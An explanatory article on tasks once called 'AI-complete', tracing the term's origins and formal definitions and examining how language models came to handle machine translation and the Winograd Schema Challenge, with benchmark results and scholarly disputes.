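# Tasks once thought to need human-level general intelligence that language models now perform, and how each case was judged

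## What did it mean to call a task AI-complete?

"AI-complete" is an informal term in artificial intelligence (AI) research for a problem that a machine could solve only if it had human-level general intelligence. A machine that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), so some writers say "AGI-complete" instead. Researchers began using the term in the 1980s, mostly for understanding language and interpreting images. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of what those researchers had in mind. People disagree about whether this is evidence of general intelligence in the models or evidence that researchers overestimated what the tasks required, partly because the term has been used in more than one sense.

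### The origin of the term

Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s, is usually credited with coining the term "AI-complete". Roman Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) and an entry on the web forum LessWrong both repeat the attribution. Yampolskiy cites nothing written by Montalvo herself, so the term may well have started in conversation.

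Erik Mueller, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the term in his 1987 thesis, *Daydreaming and Computation*. The thesis grew out of a program called DAYDREAMER, which Mueller and Dyer (1985) described in *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming*. The program generated imaginary scenarios using a memory of past experiences. They thought that people daydream partly to rehearse plans and to learn from failures. Mueller called daydreaming "one more" AI-complete problem, which suggests that he expected his readers to know the term already. He added that whoever solved any one problem in AI could solve all the others.

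A year later, Mallery (1988) used the term in a footnote to *Thinking About Foreign Policy*. He wanted computers to analyse political texts, but acknowledged that people would first need to rephrase the texts into sentences a program could parse. He explained that language processing was AI-complete because fully solving it required fully solving AI. In the meantime, he expected increasingly sophisticated partial systems, each leaving people less rephrasing to do. He thanks Montalvo, among others, for conversations that informed the report.

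The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond, added an entry for "AI-complete" in 1991. It glosses the term as "just too hard" and defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level machine intelligence. Its two examples are seeing as well as a human and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. According to the entry, all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" these problems seemed to require, although both might look like separate modules. The 1993 and 2003 versions of the entry, both titled *AI-complete*, repeat the claim about "all attempts so far" and change only the year in brackets.

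The most reputable source for the idea is an encyclopedia of AI that Stuart Shapiro edited in 1992. In a later revision of his article there, *Artificial Intelligence*, Shapiro calls an area of research AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He adds that researchers in such an area may see themselves as attacking the whole of AI from one direction.

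### The analogy with NP-completeness

The second half of the term comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Take a list of party guests, with a note of who knows whom. Finding a group of a given size in which everybody knows everybody can take an enormous search, though anyone can check a proposed group quickly. Problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way make up the class NP. ("Quick" has an exact meaning here, polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.)

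A reduction is a fast method for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that an answer to the second gives an answer to the first. For example, a host who wants a group of guests who are all strangers to one another can swap "knows" and "does not know" throughout the list of who knows whom, then look for a group of mutual acquaintances. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

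Applied to AI, the analogy implies that solving language understanding would also solve vision, planning and the rest. Mueller's remark has exactly this form. The Jargon File's definition is slightly different. It holds that a solution *presupposes* human-level intelligence, which is a claim about what the solver must contain, while a reduction concerns only what else one could do with the solver's answers. Somebody might build a system that understands language by an unforeseen route, without general intelligence. The presupposition would then be false, even if engineers could still use the system to solve other problems. Shapiro's word "equivalent" covers both claims, and most later users of the term do not seem to have distinguished them.

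### Attempts at a formal definition

Several researchers tried to make the analogy exact. In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who worked on CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors), proposed a definition that Yampolskiy quotes. They defined an AI problem as a set of questions, with a probability distribution over them and a correct answer to each, that some fraction of people can answer with better than a stated accuracy. The problem is hard if no current program reaches the required accuracy within a set time and the AI community agrees that such a program is difficult to find. Yampolskiy observes that this makes hardness depend on consensus among researchers. A problem also stops being hard under this definition once somebody writes such a program.

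Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, took another approach by modeling a computer program that can ask a human questions. They sorted problems by how much of the work the human and the machine each do. In refined versions of the model, the human takes time to answer, is correct only with some probability, or does better for a reward.

Yampolskiy builds on this. In complexity theory an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers to some type of question. His "human oracle" takes in a string of text or data and returns whatever the best human mind for the job would return, so that it has every cognitive ability that any person has. (A variant returns the average human answer.) An AI problem is then any problem that the human oracle can solve, and the definitions run parallel to those for NP:

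- A problem *C* is AI-complete if the human oracle can solve it and some polynomial-time procedure converts every AI problem into *C*.
- A problem *H* is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to *H*. People need not be able to solve *H* themselves.
- A problem is AI-easy if a program could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden respondent. He considers it complete because the judge may ask anything that a person can answer. He then reduces one task to another. A machine that answers questions at a human level, and remembers the earlier ones, could take the Turing test, so question answering is complete. A machine that understands speech could also answer written questions if text-to-speech software read them aloud, so speech understanding is complete too.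 Chess does not qualify, because a starting position can encode only a little information. He classes writing programs from a description in ordinary language as AI-hard, since some assignments, such as "write a program to pass the Turing test", might be beyond any human programmer.

So Yampolskiy did prove some tasks AI-complete under his own definitions, but his proofs establish much less than Karp's. Karp's problems have exact mathematical definitions, while nobody can specify which problems all human minds combined can solve, or how human effort grows as the questions get longer. Yampolskiy's conversions also pass the original question along almost unchanged, and all the generality comes from defining the target task as responding to any question as well as a person would. This makes the result close to a tautology. It also doesn't cover narrower versions of a task, which include every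 task that engineers build for or examiners set. Yampolskiy concedes that if each question must stand alone, machines of his time could readily cope, such as IBM's Watson, which had done remarkably well against human champions at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*.

A candidate with an exact definition can be too hard to count as AI-complete. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, thought the notion of AI-completeness worthwhile even though nobody had proved any problem AI-complete. In *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, McCarthy (2007) suggested the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its terms. Anyone who could do this, and could also find the objects whose existence a sentence asserts, could solve any problem that first-order logic can express.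 But as McCarthy pointed out, no program can decide validity for every sentence. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied the next day that the problem looked AI-hard, and would be AI-complete only if human minds could compute things that no computer can. Humans must be able to solve a problem for it to be AI-complete, and they probably cannot solve this one.

The LessWrong entry is roughly correct that people mostly use "AI-complete" to convey that a problem is very difficult. In practice, the term has never worked the way "NP-complete" does.

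### The tasks that researchers named

The following list brings together the earliest uses and the main items from Yampolskiy's survey of tasks that somebody had called AI-complete in print.

| Task | Who named it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Daydreaming | Mueller, 1987 | Solving any AI problem would solve the others |
| Understanding natural language | Mallery; Jargon File, 1991; Shapiro | It takes encyclopedic knowledge and a great deal of context |
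| Vision | Jargon File, 1991; Shapiro | Correct interpretation of an image, broadly understood, implies general intelligence |
| Problem solving and search | Shapiro | Every area of AI consists of problems to solve |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Shapiro | Together they are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence |
| Learning | Shapiro | The ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence |
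| Robotics | Shapiro | A robot in new circumstances must solve problems and learn |
| Commonsense planning; speech understanding; judging a Turing test | Shahaf and Amir | Not stated in the survey |
| Telling apart the senses of a word | Navigli and Velardi, 2005 | Not stated in the survey |
| Machine translation | An encyclopedia article that Yampolskiy consulted in 2011 | Not stated in the survey; LessWrong gives broad general knowledge |

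Yampolskiy's survey also includes odder entries, such as dreaming, foreign policy, ubiquitous computing and maintaining biomedical vocabularies. By 2010 people were using the label rather loosely.

Some of these reasons hold only because the task is defined so broadly. If "problem solving" means solving whatever problems AI researchers study, then it includes all of AI. Shapiro acknowledges this for vision, where his conclusion depends on taking "interpreting" broadly enough. The argument about language has more substance. A reader who sees that the trunk was full of water needs to know whether the story is about an elephant, a car or a suitcase. The clue may be several pages back, or in a fact about elephants that the writer never mentions because every reader knows it. No one can predict which facts a text will require, so a system that understands any text would need more or less everything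 people know, and the ability to pick out what is relevant. Much the same is true of photographs and speech.

This was a practical worry for researchers of the 1980s, because they had to put knowledge into their programs by hand. The leading technology was the expert system, a collection of rules that "knowledge engineers" obtained from human specialists. Mallery reports that a moderately complex one took about two years to build, and that even a narrow subject needed a couple of hundred rules. These systems failed whenever a task went beyond what their programmers had anticipated, a weakness researchers called brittleness. It was therefore reasonable to believe that a task that could draw on any background knowledge would require a machine that could learn about the world as people do. But this evidence could not show whether a machine might acquire the knowledge without the rest of human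 intelligence.

### Labels given beforehand and in hindsight

A published list also records what people had committed themselves to. Researchers had called language understanding, vision, speech understanding and the sorting of word senses AI-complete well before language models could do any of them, and translation had the label by 2011 at the latest. Programming was also called "AI-hard", a stronger label. Yampolskiy wrote in 2012 that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains. His simple example was a student assignment to write a tic-tac-toe game, which a language model now completes on request.

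His survey does not include working out where a photograph was taken, passing a university exam or explaining a joke. These tasks arguably fall under vision or language, but calling them AI-complete now carries less weight than doing so beforehand, when the label was a prediction that could turn out wrong. Someone who applies it after a machine has done the task can pick whichever tasks make the achievement look large.

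Hindsight can also lead people to discount what a program achieved. Yampolskiy's argument that chess was never AI-complete is decent, but he made it when chess programs already beat every human champion. Shapiro illustrates the general pattern with SAINT, James Slagle's program of the early 1960s, which solved integrals at the level of a first-year calculus student and counted as AI at the time. Once commercial software could do far more, many people stopped regarding such programs as AI, so the field, in Shapiro's words, "is left with only its failures". This tendency is usually called the AI effect.

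### What language models are

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the tokens up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions rather than merely continuing a document.

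A language model gets its background knowledge from training on text, not from rules that people enter. A network predicts the next word in a chemistry textbook better if its numbers capture some chemistry, so training on varied text gives it a great deal of general information, or at least something that serves the same purpose. Shapiro's article contained the basic ideas behind this approach. He observed that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language, and he asked why anyone would build an intelligent system when they could build a learning system and send it to school. He took both points as reasons to call the areas AI-complete.

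A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. In a common design, software cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers in the same form the network uses for tokens, so it can process pictures and words together. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Typically they give it problems with checkable answers, let it make many attempts, and adjust the network to favour the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. The steps work like scratch paper, and the model can write more of them for a harder problem.

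### Four readings of a solved case

When a language model does a task that people had called AI-complete, there are four ways to interpret the result, and more than one can be right.

- The task never needed general intelligence, and those who thought it did had overlooked an easier way of doing it.
- The test measured the skill badly, because the benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) was a proxy, an easily scored stand-in for a broader ability that the machine lacks.
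- The machine has some general intelligence, and can do the task for roughly the reason that the researchers of the 1980s would have expected.
- The machine has solved only part of the task, and still fails on cases that the full version would include.

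## Did machine translation turn out to need general intelligence?

Decades before the term "AI-complete" appeared, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained in detail why he thought a machine could not translate well. He worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s and then moved to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Bar-Hillel (1954), in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, listed what a translator of novels needs, including native-like command of the target language, knowledge of the author's life and culture, and imagination. Time's *Science* column reported that he had given up all hope for literature and was aiming at technical prose instead. Within a few years he had given up on that too. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that even for scientific texts, the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

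### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). It uses the example of a boy called Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and most other languages have separate words for the two, so a translator has to choose.

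Readers take "pen" to mean an enclosure without noticing the choice. According to Bar-Hillel, they can do this because they know roughly how big things are, and so know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. Neither the story nor a dictionary gives these sizes. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program would let a computer make the same choice, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

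Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the early research, had suggested that an ambiguous word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, and that a machine could take in the whole paragraph, or the whole book, and still lack the fact needed to identify the right meaning.

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why one couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know an unlimited number of facts. Somebody who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. He accepted that a machine might infer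 facts this way, but nobody had seriously proposed how to make it do so in the circumstances where a person would.

Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and conceded that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occur at all, somebody has to check the output. He also warned against being impressed by partial success. If a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program settles all but four words, with three candidates left for each, only 81 renderings (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) remain and the job looks nearly finished. Bar-Hillel thought that the remaining choices would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few percent would stay out of reach forever.

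The first part of his argument is much better than the second. He shows convincingly that good translation draws on knowledge that is not in the text. He then infers that no machine could have this knowledge, mainly because there was no serious proposal in 1960 for giving it to one. That is weak evidence for a claim about every imaginable program. His colleagues still seem to have found the argument persuasive. Oettinger (1963), another early researcher in the field, called the critique too well known to repeat and agreed with its main outlines.

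### How programs came to choose the right word

Early translation programs used dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began to use statistics instead. Given a source sentence *s*, their method looks for the target sentence *t* with the highest value of

P(*t*) × P(*s* | *t*).

The first factor is the probability that somebody would write *t*, which engineers estimated from how often short runs of words occur in the target language. The second is the probability that *s* corresponds to *t*, which they estimated by counting which words and phrases line up in large collections of texts and their human translations. By Bayes' rule, the best *t* under this formula is the most probable translation of *s*.

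Such a system can translate "pen" correctly if a neighbouring word, such as "ink", indicates which sense is meant. It is much less useful for the Little John example, because long runs of words rarely recur, so its counts cover only a few words at a time. Bar-Hillel (1960) had devoted a section of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* to criticising the "overestimation of statistics", and his doubts were reasonable for this generation of programs.

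Neural translation, which Google adopted in 2016, replaced the counts with a network that represents each word as a list of numbers and then revises that list based on the other words. In the design that has dominated since 2017, the network computes a weight for every other word available to it and mixes in information from each word in proportion to its weight. After many rounds of this, "pen" in a sentence about toddlers has quite different numbers from "pen" in a sentence about ink. But these systems learned mostly from pairs of translated sentences and usually translated one sentence at a time, so they usually had to translate "The box was in the pen" without the surrounding sentences about the boy and his toys.

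Language models removed both limits. They take in whole documents, and their developers train them on general text, only a little of which is translation. Stories about small children often mention playpens and what people put in them, so a model trained to predict such stories learns to give words related to playpens a higher probability after "toy box" and "Little John". When the model translates the story, this affects which French or Czech word it chooses next. This is close to Weaver's idea of reading enough words on either side, with training supplying the background knowledge that Bar-Hillel said the machine would lack.

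A model may get the story right without using the sizes of boxes and pens, because the word "toy" may be enough. Bar-Hillel gave a harder test in passing with the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". They contain the same words, so a program that only tracks which words occur together cannot tell them apart. It also needs some information about which object can hold the other.

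### The human-parity dispute

In 2016 Google described its neural system as "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) claimed that a Microsoft system had reached parity with professional translators on news text. The system was tested on the Chinese–English news test from the 2017 round of WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions. Bilingual raters scored translations one sentence at a time, without being told which came from a machine. Parity meant that there was no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine's translations and those of professional translators. Microsoft's system met this standard, and it scored clearly higher than non-professionals recruited online.

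Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, checked whether tests that found no difference between human and machine translation were too blunt to detect one. They showed raters a human and a machine translation side by side, either of a single sentence or of a whole document, and asked which was more faithful to the original and which was better English. Raters preferred the human translation more strongly when they saw the whole document. This makes sense because a name that changes its spelling between paragraphs, or a "he" that should be "she", looks fine in a sentence by itself.

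In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test were originally English and had been translated into Chinese for it. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translators did better than the machine. The study also found that professional translators, when acting as judges, agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

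So Microsoft's result was probably correct for the test it used, but the test was a poor measure of how well a system translates news. The dispute improved the tests. Several of the critics wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which calls for professional raters, whole documents and original source texts. By 2025 WMT was using all three, so parity on its tests is now considerably stronger evidence of human-quality translation than it was in 2018.

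### Hofstadter and Google Translate

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought the trouble went deeper than the choice of test. In "The Shallowness of Google Translate", published in *The Atlantic* in January 2018, he tried the program on French, German and Chinese. The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes his opening example, about a couple who own two of everything: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so Google Translate produced the equivalent of "his car and his car" and lost the point of the remark. A French speaker would add *à lui* and *à elle* ("of his", "of hers"). In the German passage, the program translated a word for women scientists as just "scientists". For Chinese, he used a memoir by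 Yang Jiang, whose prose he describes in *South Study Walking* as educated but not especially obscure.

Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* quotes Hofstadter's account of how he translates. He reads the text until its ideas call up related scenes in his mind, and only then looks for a natural way to describe such a situation in the other language. Google Translate, he argued, has no such ideas, because its symbols have no connection with experience of the world. In his view, it processes text without reading it, which is why it makes mistakes that no competent person would make. He also rejected the common practice of having a person correct the machine's draft. Visual Thesaurus' *Machine Translation Dreams* quotes him as saying that serious artists do not start from error-ridden work and patch it, and that "translation is an art".

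Some readers took this as a forecast. In a headline for *Translation Is Messy* (2018), Longreads wrote that Google Translate "will never be very good" at translation. In *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit agreed that Google Translate did not usually match good human translators, but thought Hofstadter went badly wrong in a few places.

Hofstadter's examples are good evidence about Google Translate in 2018. They are much weaker evidence about machines in general, since he chose a few passages and tried them on one system that did nothing except translate. His argument also commits him to more than he may have wanted. If translating well requires understanding, then a program that translates well must understand something. To avoid that conclusion he would have to say that good translation is possible without understanding, and then the errors would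 no longer prove much. (Hofstadter later changed his mind about language models.)

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough comparison of human and machine translation so far. The organisers gathered 60 systems and had people judge translations in 16 language pairs. For news, speech and social media, they picked texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate. For most pairs, annotators marked every error as minor or major and gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the annotators and systems differed.

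| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had a human translation. The best system overall, Google's general-purpose reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs and equalled or beat the human translation in ten of those. One of the ten involves Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Gemini's 0.2-point lead there means very little, because the annotators hardly agreed with one another and gave even the human translation less than 10 points.

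At WMT, "better than human" means better than translations by professionals that, as Kocmi and colleagues point out, do not get the editing a published book or a sworn translation would. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed the expert error annotations from earlier rounds and found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human segments, depending on the language pair. The human translation had ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. In many languages, machines have overtaken ordinary commissioned translation, which is what most customers buy, but they have not necessarily overtaken the best translators.

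The titles of the organisers' yearly reports show the change. The 2023 title described language models as "here but not quite there yet". The 2024 title described machine translation as "not solved yet", and the 2025 title included the phrase "time to stop evaluating on easy test sets".

In 2026 the organisers largely stopped comparing systems with people. WMT (2026) encouraged its human translators to start from machine output, much as Bar-Hillel had recommended that a person correct a machine's draft. For many language pairs it provided no human translation. As a result, there is no longer an independent human standard for judging parity. The organisers also broadened the task by counting it as an error if a system ignored instructions, such as those about formality or a glossary.

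Annotators still marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded about half of them major, according to *In the Blind* (2026). That total includes both weak and strong systems, so it shows that the test was hard for the field as a whole but doesn't give an error rate for the best models.

### Literature, small languages and awkward sentences

Bar-Hillel gave up on machine translation of literature first, but in 2025 literature received the highest scores of any kind of text. From English to Chinese, the best system scored 98.3 on fiction and 83.7 on speech, and the lower speech score was probably due in large part to errors in the automatic transcript. But the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had too few stories to select hard ones. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that marking errors may also reward a translation that is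 correct but flat. A translation can lose the author's voice without containing an error to mark. So models can clearly translate the plot and sentences of ordinary fiction, but this test could not show whether they can do what Hofstadter called art.

Machine translation of languages with little written text has improved quickly. Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, tested current models on 64 lower-resource languages paired with English. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1 out of 100 and GPT-6.1 Sol 93.8, about the same as for more widely used languages. Tencent's own previous translation model had scored 67.8. Other language models assigned these scores, and such judges can disagree considerably. On translation between Mandarin and a group of languages that includes Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92 under one scoring method and 72 under another. Human judges have seen less of this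 progress, and the Icelandic and Estonian results of 2025 show that a language can have plenty of books and newspapers and still be difficult for machine translation.

Specialist vocabulary also remains difficult. WMT (2025) described general translation between major languages as nearly human in quality, but called scientific, financial and legal texts, where terms must be exact and consistent, "far from being solved". Errors persist in everyday material too. When Tencent's team examined 5,000 real-world samples from their previous model, 56% contained at least one accuracy problem. Their new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43% but did not eliminate them.

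Good models can still mistranslate sentences like Bar-Hillel's. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that a person can translate correctly and most leading systems cannot. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". It is wrong here because the nurses hold a men's record and so must be men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used its plural, *sestry*.

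These models probably had the information that men hold men's records but did not apply it. That was the other half of Bar-Hillel's worry, that a machine would not make the right inference at the right moment. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because contributors looked for inputs that machines would mistranslate, and the platform accepted one only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed. Bar-Hillel did not know how common sentences like his were either. He argued that a single one is enough to require a human checker, which is still good advice for contracts or medical instructions.

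### How much intelligence did it take?

Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs something like an encyclopedia, but he wrongly believed that no machine could have one. Translation was therefore not a shallow task, which would have been the easiest explanation for machines' success at it. Programs that used only dictionaries, rules or counts of short phrases did hit the limits he described, and the large improvements came with training on general text.

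The stronger claim, that a machine must have human-level general intelligence before it can translate well, looks false. Google Translate was useful to millions of people in 2018 and could only translate. Solving translation did not also solve vision or planning, although the analogy with NP-completeness suggests it would. If anything, work on general models helped translation, since companies built general language models and found that they translated better than most systems designed for the purpose.

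Tencent's results suggest that translation requires little of that generality. Its largest new translation model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which is tiny by current standards. It averaged 88.5 on the general tests, against 92.1 for GPT-6.1 Sol, although the scores again come from AI judges. A small model can evidently hold enough general knowledge to translate most texts. The larger models had the greatest advantage in translating between Mandarin and minority languages, and a much smaller one on widely used languages.

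## Why did the authors of the Winograd Schema Challenge say its defeat proved little?

Bar-Hillel's sentence about a toy box in a pen showed that readers sometimes need to know the sizes of things to tell what a word means. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines with sentences of this kind. He called the test the Winograd Schema Challenge and expected that a machine would need common sense to pass it. Language models had more or less passed it by the end of 2019. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) concluded that they had done so without showing much common sense. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, co-wrote the paper.

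### How a schema works

The Winograd Schema Challenge is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language understanding contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. Grammar allows either reading in both versions, so readers must be relying on what they know about councils and demonstrations.

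Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but if the last word is "small", it is the suitcase. A pair of sentences like this counts as a Winograd schema if it meets six conditions:

- The sentences are identical except for one or two words.
- Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun that could stand for either.
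- The natural reading of the pronoun differs between the two sentences.
- The meanings of single words do not settle the matter. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, because pills cannot be pregnant.
- Words that often occur together do not settle it either. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" fails, because people write about fast racecars much more than fast school buses.
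- Both sentences sound natural, and are so easy that a reader may not notice any ambiguity.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" for both versions of the trophy schema, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". Any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right about exactly one of them and has a 50% chance of getting the question right. To do better, a program has to use the changed word, and the conditions about word meanings and common pairings are meant to rule out easy ways of using it.

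The same problem arises in translation. German has different words for "it" depending on the noun's gender, so a program translating "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made" has to work out which tool was poorly made.

### What a solution was supposed to show

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern offered the test as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine can dodge the questions. They considered claiming that anything that answers a series of schemas correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense that people do, but they preferred the weaker claim that it is behaving in a way we would call thinking in a person. Even the weaker claim comes close to treating the task of working out what a pronoun refers to as AI-complete, meaning that it requires human-level general intelligence.

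They called it "wildly implausible" that a program could use statistics about "feared" and "advocated" to switch its answer, and doubted that a large collection of text would help much. They thought the most promising approach was the one McCarthy had pioneered, in which programmers write facts in a formal language and give the machine procedures for reasoning with them. But they were willing to accept statistical methods if those turned out to work better.

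The schemas drew on many kinds of knowledge. In one, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader has to say which of them is "hurt" or "ungrateful". Others involve pillars that block the view of a stage, or sacks stacked on top of one another. The designers assumed that a machine able to handle all this would also know much more, and would have some way of learning what it didn't know.

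Writing the schemas was harder than expected. Davis wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing about three each day. Many promising ideas failed. For example, "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish" looked usable until he noticed that people say "foolish mistake" far more often than "foolish book". The collection grew to 150 schemas, and researchers usually report scores on a standard set of 273 sentences. Critics later found that simple word associations reveal the answer in 37 of those sentences.

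### From near chance to 90%

The organisers held the challenge as a contest only once, in New York in 2016. Six systems entered, and a program needed to score 90% to win $25,000. The first round used 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, which are easier to collect than true schemas. In one, from a children's book, Mama sits down beside Sarah, and "gently she stroked her hair and let the child weep".

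Walsh (2017), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, reports that the best entry in the contest scored 58%, though the organisers first announced 48% because of an error in their input file. Guessing would have scored about 45%, since some questions had more than two possible answers, while people had scored 92% on a set of schemas. Most of the other entries contained only the knowledge needed for published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. According to the organisers' web page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and there was no second round, so the contest never reached the schemas themselves. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023), in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, add that the sponsor, the software company Nuance, had stopped offering the prize by 2018.

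By then researchers had begun to try language models. The simplest method replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn and checks which version the model assigns a higher probability, such as "because the trophy is too large" or "because the suitcase is too large". In 2018 this method answered 63.7% of the standard set correctly.

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, reached 72.5% in May 2019. They started from BERT, a Google model that had learned to fill in missing words in a large quantity of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. Most of the benefit came from about 1,300 pronoun problems that undergraduates had written for an earlier project. For each sentence *s*, they hid the pronoun and adjusted BERT to reduce the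 quantity

−log P(*c*₁ | *s*) + α × max(0, log P(*c*₂ | *s*) − log P(*c*₁ | *s*) + β),

where *c*₁ is the right noun and *c*₂ the wrong one. The first term shrinks as the right noun becomes more probable. The second is a penalty, with weight α, that disappears only once the right noun beats the wrong one by a margin β.

BERT scored 61.9% before fine-tuning, and training on the students' problems alone raised this to 71.4%. Pairs were useful for training too. When trained on half of the problems, the model scored 70.3% if the twins stayed together and 66.3% if it saw only one of each pair. The gain did not come only from word association, because the model did almost as well on sentences where word association didn't give away the answer (72.0%) as on those where it did (75.7%). But its grasp of the sentences was weak. When the team swapped the two parties in a sentence, which should reverse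 the answer, the model correctly switched only 55% of the time.

In November 2019, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues) reported 90.1% accuracy on the challenge. The team used RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, and fine-tuned it on about 41,000 new problems. RoBERTa had already reached 83.1% when fine-tuned on the students' problems. Better pretraining therefore added roughly 12 points over BERT, and the larger set of practice problems added roughly 7 more.

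| Year | Model | Practice on pronoun problems | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A group of small language models | None | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Students' problems and sentences from Wikipedia | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

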